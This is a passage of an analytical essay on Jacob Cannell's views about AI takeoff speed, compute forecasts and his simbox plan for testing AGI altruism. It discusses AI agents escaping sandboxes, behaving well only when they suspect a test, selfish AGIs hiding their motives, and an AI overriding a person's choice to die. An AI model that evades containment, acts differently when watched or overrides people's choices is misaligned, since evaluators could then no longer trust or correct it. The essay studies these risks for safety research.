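Cannell also estimated that for AI to replace half the American workforce over a few years, Nvidia would have to sell 30 million top GPUs a year, bringing in $300 billion in annual data-centre revenue. That was 30 times its revenue at the time, and he extrapolated from its growth that it would reach that level around 2028. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026) gives quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about 93% of it from data centres. That comes to about $430 billion a year in data-centre revenue, so Nvidia passed his figure at least a year early. AI had not replaced half the workforce by then, so his estimate was more accurate about demand for chips than about their effect on jobs.

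He was more pessimistic about the chips themselves, arguing in April 2023 that Moore's law, the steady shrinking of transistors, was close to its end. The LessWrong user habryka offered to bet him $1,000 at even odds that computing per dollar would keep doubling at least every three years for the next six years. Cannell wanted to settle the definitions first, and no bet followed.

He later commented that his claim was about transistor density, and that he expected computing per dollar to keep improving for a while even without Moore's law. He also said he probably should have taken a narrow version of the bet, because the H100's price had risen about as much as its speed. But one generation of chips is weak evidence for a six-year bet. Another commenter cited an estimate that computing per dollar doubles about every 2.1 years, and at that rate habryka would have won.

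### The case against a sudden jump

A hard takeoff is a sudden jump from roughly human-level AI to AI far more capable than people. In the version Cannell attributes to Yudkowsky, an AGI slightly smarter than people rewrites its own code, becomes orders of magnitude more capable within days or hours, and kills everyone with molecular machines. Cannell replied in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023) that such a jump needs enormous gains in efficiency, and that the brain's efficiency leaves little room for them.

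The gains could come from molecular machines, better chips or better software. Cannell thinks living cells already build and copy things with nearly the least possible energy, so molecular machines would not be much better. New chips take months or years to make. He argues that evolution and human researchers found much the same software solution, large networks that learn from experience, so a vastly better one is unlikely.

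To show what is at stake, he supposed that matching one brain takes 10 GPUs and 10 kilowatts, and that defeating humanity takes the equivalent of 10 billion brains. The AI would then need 100 billion GPUs and 100 terawatts, far more electricity than the world produces. If a machine could be a million times more efficient, it would need only 100,000 GPUs and a 100-megawatt power plant.

Habryka answered that a superintelligence could build a brain the size of a factory. This is a strong reply, because the 10 billion brains are an assumption. A one-gigawatt power station could run the equivalent of 100,000 people at 10 kilowatts each, and they would never sleep and could share whatever any of them learned. Cannell replied that the clusters used to train leading models are already the size of factories, and that adding more of them is the slow growth he expects. He accepts that AI can far surpass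 people but disputes how quickly it could do so.

Another objection is that whether a system is an AGI depends on its ability, not its energy use. A server that draws 10 kilowatts, 1,000 times the power of a 10-watt brain, uses $1 of electricity an hour at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. Renting Cannell's 10 GPUs at the typical Vast.ai price for an H100 costs about $28 an hour, so the chips cost far more than the electricity, and the total is comparable to an ordinary wage in a rich country.

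Cannell himself has given a much lower estimate. A thousand GPUs that together hold a brain-sized network could run about 1,000 copies of it at once, so each agent would need only one GPU, or about $5,000 a year at Vast.ai's 2022 prices. He agreed that a machine 100 or 1,000 times less efficient than the brain could still be an AGI. He thinks efficiency matters more after AGI arrives, because it affects how fast an AGI can turn money and energy into a better successor. The argument about the brain's physical limits is therefore of little use for predicting when AGI will arrive, and it is relevant to takeoff only if hardware limits AI progress.

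### Could an AI just get more chips?

In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, published the same month, Cannell calculated how fast an AGI could retrain itself. He estimated that the world had under a million top GPUs, which together could perform about 10²⁶ operations a day. If a human-level AGI took 10²⁶ operations to train and each better version took ten times as many as the last, the first improvement would occupy all of those GPUs for ten days. An AGI could not easily get access to them, either. From his experience running Vast.ai, Cannell estimated that only about a tenth were available to rent, and that renting all of them would cost more than $20 million a day.

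This was a good argument in 2023, but it has weakened. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that rate, it is now roughly 70 times what it was when Cannell wrote. At full efficiency, a developer with a tenth of it could perform 10²⁷ operations in about a day and a half, and 10²⁸ in two weeks. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year while raw computing grew 2.6 times, so raw operations understate the change. Cannell's calculation still makes a jump of many orders of magnitude within hours very unlikely if it has to come from compute, but it no longer rules out a large step within weeks.

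Cannell did foresee part of this. He wrote that each year of growth without a sudden takeoff also strengthens the people and AI systems that a runaway AGI would have to overcome.

### Software and the speed of research

Cannell concedes that most of the uncertainty lies in software, where he has no calculation like the one for GPUs. Recent evidence suggests that software had more room for improvement than he thought. Many of Anthropic's 2026 models used at most ten times the compute of GPT-4 but are far more capable. Better algorithms, better data and new kinds of training must account for much of the difference. Epoch AI also finds that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology (Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). But these gains accumulated over several years, and many came from large teams running expensive experiments.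 This is closer to the gradual progress Cannell expected than to an AGI rewriting itself overnight.

It is unclear whether AI will now speed up the research. In the October report, Google DeepMind found no significant acceleration in its own progress. Its internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate, and it credited an above-trend result for its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and better organisation. A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). The two statements are hard to reconcile, and the report deserves more weight because it rests on measurements.

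The models themselves show some sign of acceleration. Bogaart and colleagues noted that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored above Epoch AI's earlier trend for reasoning models. However, one score does not establish a new trend. Even if AI speeds up research several times over, experiments still take time to run, so a jump within a day is unlikely.

Cannell's case against a takeoff within hours or days therefore seems sound, mainly because training and experiments take time. His case against one lasting a year or two is much weaker, because it depends on there being little left to gain from better software. He does not think a slow takeoff would be safe. He put the chance of doom at perhaps 5 to 10%, and expects that if AI ends humanity, it will probably do so by gradually outcompeting people economically. Takeoff speed matters most for alignment, because a jump within hours would give developers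 only one attempt at it. Cannell expects them to have many, partly because he wants them to test new AGIs in simulated worlds first.

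## Can an AI's altruism be developed and tested in a simulated world?

In September 2022 Cannell published *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, a plan for building AGI that cares about people. LOVE stands for "Learning Other's Values or Empowerment". A simbox, short for simulation sandbox, is a closed simulated world in which AI agents grow up. Developers would watch how the agents treat each other, rework the designs that turn out selfish, and use an altruistic design for the AGI they release. Engineers already test cars and nuclear weapons in simulations, and Cannell thinks AGI is probably more dangerous than either.

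The idea goes back to a post Cannell wrote soon after joining LessWrong, *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes* (2010). He proposed raising a community of AIs in a virtual universe where they would think they were human and would not try to escape, because they would have no reason to believe in an outside world. One commenter compared this to a group of ten-year-olds trying to fool a brilliant adult manipulator. Cannell answered that confining an AI that knows about its captors is a very different problem from confining one that has no idea they exist.

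In 2010 he also wanted the AIs to do useful research for the people outside, so their world had to contain much of our science. By 2022 he was calling the old post "prescient but flawed". He now wanted the simulated worlds only for developing and testing designs, so they could be far less like ours.

### From selfish to altruistic

Cannell expects AGI to resemble the brain, since he thinks the brain is already close to the most efficient design. He therefore models his agent on a child who starts out selfish and grows up to care about others. The agent develops in four steps:

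1. It learns by seeking empowerment, or influence over its own future. This gives it a reason to explore and practise before it has any other goal.
2. It lives among other agents and learns to predict them, which requires a model of what they want.
3. A matching mechanism connects that model to the agent's own goals.
4. The new goals gradually replace the original drive, and the agent ends up acting for others.

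Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, defined empowerment as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its sensors:

empowerment = max I(A; S)

A is a sequence of the agent's next actions, and S is what its sensors register afterward. I(A; S) is the mutual information between them, the number of bits the actions reveal about the result. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose among these sequences. If the result of every sequence is fully predictable, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results the agent can bring about. Someone who can walk into any of eight rooms has 3 bits of empowerment, and someone locked in one room has none.

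In simple simulations, agents that maximise approximations of this quantity move to the centres of rooms, pick up keys and escape predators. The definition has a loophole, because an agent in front of a mirror can control much of what it sees without having any power over the world. Cannell therefore prefers to let S stand for the state of the world.

Cannell admits that the last step, in which the agent becomes altruistic, is tricky to time, and he offers no schedule for it. An agent that turns altruistic too early may learn too little, including about the people it is supposed to help, but one that turns too late will already be powerful while it is still selfish.

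### Connecting knowledge to goals

Cannell thinks it is easy for an agent to learn people's values and hard to make it care about them. An agent that has to cooperate and compete with others must work out what they want in order to predict them, but it could use that knowledge as a con man does, without caring about them. A designer can't simply wire in the caring at the start, because the neurons that will represent other people's wishes don't exist yet and could form anywhere among billions.

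Cannell thinks evolution solved the same problem through what he calls correlation-guided proxy matching. Imprinting in birds shows how this could work. A newly hatched gosling has to follow its mother, but its genes can't contain a detailed picture of her. They can build a circuit that responds to a crude cue, such as a large object moving nearby. The learning parts of the gosling's brain form a detailed image of whatever it is looking at. The circuit and the image are active at the same time, so the brain links them, and from then on the gosling follows its own mother. If the first large moving object is a person, the gosling follows the person instead. Cannell counts such mistakes as evidence for his theory, since matching should fail when early experience is unusual.

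In human altruism, the crude signals might be facial expressions and tone of voice. Copying all of these instincts into a machine would be laborious, so Cannell suggests that developers instead train a first generation of agents, search their networks for the part that represents what others want, and build a trimmed copy of it into the next generation as an inborn detector.

In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, Byrnes (2022) thinks proxy matching is on the right track, and had been working on something similar. But he won't be reassured until somebody specifies the exact signal to use. A person who feels bad on noticing that someone else is helpless may help, but can also get rid of the feeling by looking away or deciding that the other person doesn't count. Byrnes also suspects that human social instincts consist of perhaps 30 separate reactions, where Cannell might expect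 five. Cannell agrees that working them out is a large research project, and wants to use simboxes for much of it.

### Why empower people?

In October 2022 Cannell followed up with *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, which argued that a safe AI doesn't need an accurate model of human values. Those values are complicated and change over time, so an AI's errors in modeling them grow as it plans further ahead. But almost any long-term aim is easier to reach with more health, wealth and knowledge. An AI that empowers people would therefore help them without knowing exactly what they want.

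This would make a selfish AGI and an altruistic one nearly identical, except that the selfish one would estimate its own empowerment and the altruistic one would estimate people's. Both would start by gathering resources and abilities, and Cannell concedes that people could hardly tell them apart early on by what they said or did. This is a large part of why he wants simboxes.

Small experiments support the basic idea. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) trained an assistant in a simple grid world to maximise the options of a "leader" whose goals it did not know. The assistant opened a door for the leader and moved out of its way. But when the assistant planned only a few steps ahead, it blocked the leader from entering a narrow tunnel with a reward at the far end, because the leader would have had fewer options inside. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024)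 presents a related method that works in more complex environments. Cannell points out that the grid-world assistant avoids his hardest problem, because it never has to find the leader's interests inside a complicated model it has learned.

### One run of the test

The simplest simbox could be a text game in which a language model describes the world and the agents type their actions. A middle version might resemble Minecraft, and the most advanced would be a realistic fantasy world where magic replaces technology. Magic gives the agents hard problems to solve, and even an equivalent of nuclear weapons, without teaching them about computers.

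Suppose developers want to test one design in such a world. Cannell estimates that 1,000 GPUs could run 100 to 1,000 agents at once if the agents shared most of what they had learned. The developers spread the agents over many parallel worlds so that the agents do not keep meeting their own clones. The agents are born, learn a language, make allies and try to survive. They have no words for computation or simulation, and no sign that anyone is watching.

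Outside the simulation, panels of people read the agents' thoughts and score how they treat each other. A narrower AI learns to predict these scores so the judging can cover more decisions. The scores never enter the simulation, which keeps the agents from learning to please the judges.

Eventually one agent masters magic strong enough to rule its world. It can then either die to bring all the others back to life and give them lasting power, or keep its power forever, in which case the others are lost. The developers can also copy the losers out of the simulation, dead or alive, and ask them which winner's world they would choose to live in.

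The final choice makes this a much better test than everyday behaviour. Kindness is often useful because it wins allies, but a ruler with unlimited power no longer needs any. One choice is weak evidence about a design, though, so developers would need many runs. They would also keep the designs that score well and drop the others, so the scores would still influence later agents. After enough rounds, this could favour designs that are altruistic only in the situations the judges test.

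Belief in a god who rewards good deeds after death would spoil the test, because it gives an agent a selfish reason to sacrifice itself. Developers could look for this motive in the agent's thoughts, but checking every important decision may take too many resources. Cannell would rather design cultures without such beliefs, and cites Confucianism as evidence that this is possible. Belief in a god who judged people by standards unrelated to altruism would also be acceptable. In Aztec religion, for example, people who drowned or were struck by lightning went to a special paradise. Cannell was more open to using religion in 2010, when he considered a world whose operators performed miracles and used heaven and hell to motivate the AIs.

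### Would the results carry over?

Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, sees promise in simboxes but expects the plan to fail by default, mainly because of computing costs. In *Blog post review* (2022) he describes a conflict between realism and containment. A simulated village may be enough to expose a psychopath, but a larger society is needed to show how an AI treats strangers and rival groups. An AI might also be less ambitious in a world with few resources than it would be in ours, while plentiful resources might tempt it to build enormous computers.

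Cannell replied that the simulated physics can rule out computers by making minds separate from matter. Game characters that take little compute can fill out the population. McCluskey is fairly confident that researchers could keep an AGI contained if that were their top priority, but becomes moderately worried once they trade containment off against other goals.

Cannell argues that developers have to train many experimental versions of an AGI anyway, so doing all of this in simboxes would add only the cost of one final training run in the real world. He expects an agent to need about 20 years of experience, which parallel copies could gather 100 times faster, in about 73 days. At Vast.ai's typical price in November 2026, renting 1,000 H100s for 73 days would cost about $5 million.

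McCluskey objects that evolution may have spent half a billion years finding the inborn nudges that make people altruistic. Finding substitutes by trial and error could take many runs. A thousand runs would cost $5 billion at this rate, which the largest developers could afford. But the rate is probably too low, since models trained with more computing than Cannell's estimate for a human have not reached AGI.

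Byrnes is more worried about the difference between the simulated world and ours. He thinks simbox testing is an excellent idea and that researchers should start building the tools for it now. But he sees it as an extra safeguard on top of a theory that already gives good reasons to expect altruism. Without such a theory, the same training procedure might produce a kind agent in a world without computers and a dangerous one in ours.

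Cannell answered that people born in the year 2000 are about as altruistic as people born 2,000 years earlier, even though they know far more. That is some evidence that altruism can survive a change in knowledge. But an AGI raised in the real world would learn that it can copy itself and that its makers can switch it off, which was true of none of those people. It might also read about simboxes and wonder whether it was in one, so Byrnes has the better argument here. Cannell accepts that simboxes alone are not enough for safety, but he expects progress to come mostly from tinkering, as it has in the rest of deep learning.

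### Do people want to be empowered?

People often give up options on purpose. A person who spends $100 on a good meal has less money afterward, and an AI that maximized only their future options would favor saving it. One commenter on the empowerment essay cited an experiment in which an AI copilot helped people land a simulated spacecraft. When the researchers gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot kept the craft hovering, since landing would have reduced the pilot's options. Cannell replied that the game was too short to be a fair test, and that with limited fuel and years of life after the mission, landing safely would be the most empowering choice.

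That deals with the lander, but not with people who want to give up their options for good. Another commenter imagined someone who decides to die after living fully for 500 years. Cannell acknowledged that an AI devoted to that person's empowerment would never want them to die, and argued that any well-aligned AI would prevent it. The commenter thought that if the person had to overpower or bargain with the AI, alignment had failed.

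Byrnes makes the same point on a larger scale. People want power so that they can eventually exchange it for things like friendship, beauty and fun. An AI that always wants them to have more power later will never want them to make the exchange. It might even change them so that they no longer want to. For example, if automatic contracts worked better than trust, the AI could give people more power by removing their desire for friendship.

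Cannell's answer is to have the AI maximise the empowerment people will have at a set date, such as 2048, regardless of how they use it afterwards. Byrnes agreed that this would solve the specific problem he had raised. Cannell would also have the AI learn people's short-term wishes directly, which explains the "almost" in his title, and use a cautious definition of humanity so that it does not alter people too much. These are sensible fixes, but they bring back much of the work that empowerment was supposed to avoid, because the AI now has to learn what people enjoy, how they weigh the present against the future, and which changes would turn them into different people.

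There may also be a mathematical reason not to push empowerment to its limit. Sensorimotor AI's *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2026) summarises a proof by the researcher David Abel that no agent can maximise both empowerment and plasticity. Plasticity, the reverse of empowerment, measures how much an agent's observations shape its actions. A person with maximum control over the world would therefore have to give up some of their capacity to be changed by it, a capacity many people value.

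### Duties to simulated minds

Agents similar enough to people to make the test informative may also be able to suffer. In 2010, a commenter asked Cannell whether he realised he was suggesting "putting an entire civilization into a jar for economic gain". Cannell replied that the moral implications were complex and that he had not considered them.

In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022), Cannell wrote that, other things being equal, we should treat simulated minds as we would want to be treated if we were them. He suggests avoiding or faking some of their pain, and storing every agent of moral worth instead of deleting it, so that it can live again. Storing 10 terabytes, roughly enough for one brain's connections, cost about $100 a year at the time. If future hardware is as efficient as the brain, running a mind would take 10 watts, or about $10 of electricity a year.

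He does not think these duties outweigh the danger of losing control to a selfish AI. That priority is defensible, but storage makes up for only part of the harm. The plan still requires deceiving the agents about their whole world and putting them through a harsh life, and an agent that dies in a failed run may wait a very long time for a second life.

### Simboxes and today's models

Cannell wanted to keep any untested AGI away from the internet, which he called a "precious, dangerous data bounty". Developers instead train the leading models on huge amounts of internet text, including explanations of how researchers test AI, so these models have the knowledge that a simbox is meant to withhold.

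Language models can also recognise tests when asked to. For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and others from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for human judges and 50% for guessing. Gemini and the human judges both did better when the transcripts showed an AI carrying out tasks as an agent, as it would in a simbox. The study did not measure how often models recognise tests unprompted.

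This makes good behaviour in tests harder to interpret. Apollo Research, which examines models for deception, found no egregious misalignment in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The LessWrong post *Apollo Research did not find any instances of egregious misalignment in Claude* discusses whether this means we are safe. The finding does not show that we are if the model could tell it was being watched. Cannell was right that a test of altruism works best on an agent that does not suspect it is being tested.

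Simulated societies of language-model agents are the nearest thing to a simbox so far. In *Generative Agents* (2023), Park, O'Brien, Cai and colleagues put 25 agents in a small virtual town. The researchers gave one agent the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party. The agents spread the invitation, and five guests turned up. Piatti, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues came closer to testing altruism in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), where agents shared a resource, such as a lake of fish, that would collapse if they took too much. Even the best model kept the resource going in fewer than 54% of runs. Today's models may well do better, but their training data also includes a great deal about overfishing, so they can produce the expected answer whether or not they are altruistic.

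Nobody appears to have built a simbox in Cannell's sense. The agents in these societies were trained elsewhere and had already learned what a simulation is. The grid-world assistants have no concept of a simulation, but they are far too simple to have motives worth testing. Even Cannell's text game has a weakness, because the language model that describes the world was trained on internet text and could introduce modern ideas.

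If developers had pursued AGI through increasingly rich games, as Cannell expected, simboxes would have cost almost nothing extra. They chose internet text instead, so a company that wanted to test its design in a simbox would have to train a second model from scratch without internet data, and that model might behave quite differently from the one it planned to release.
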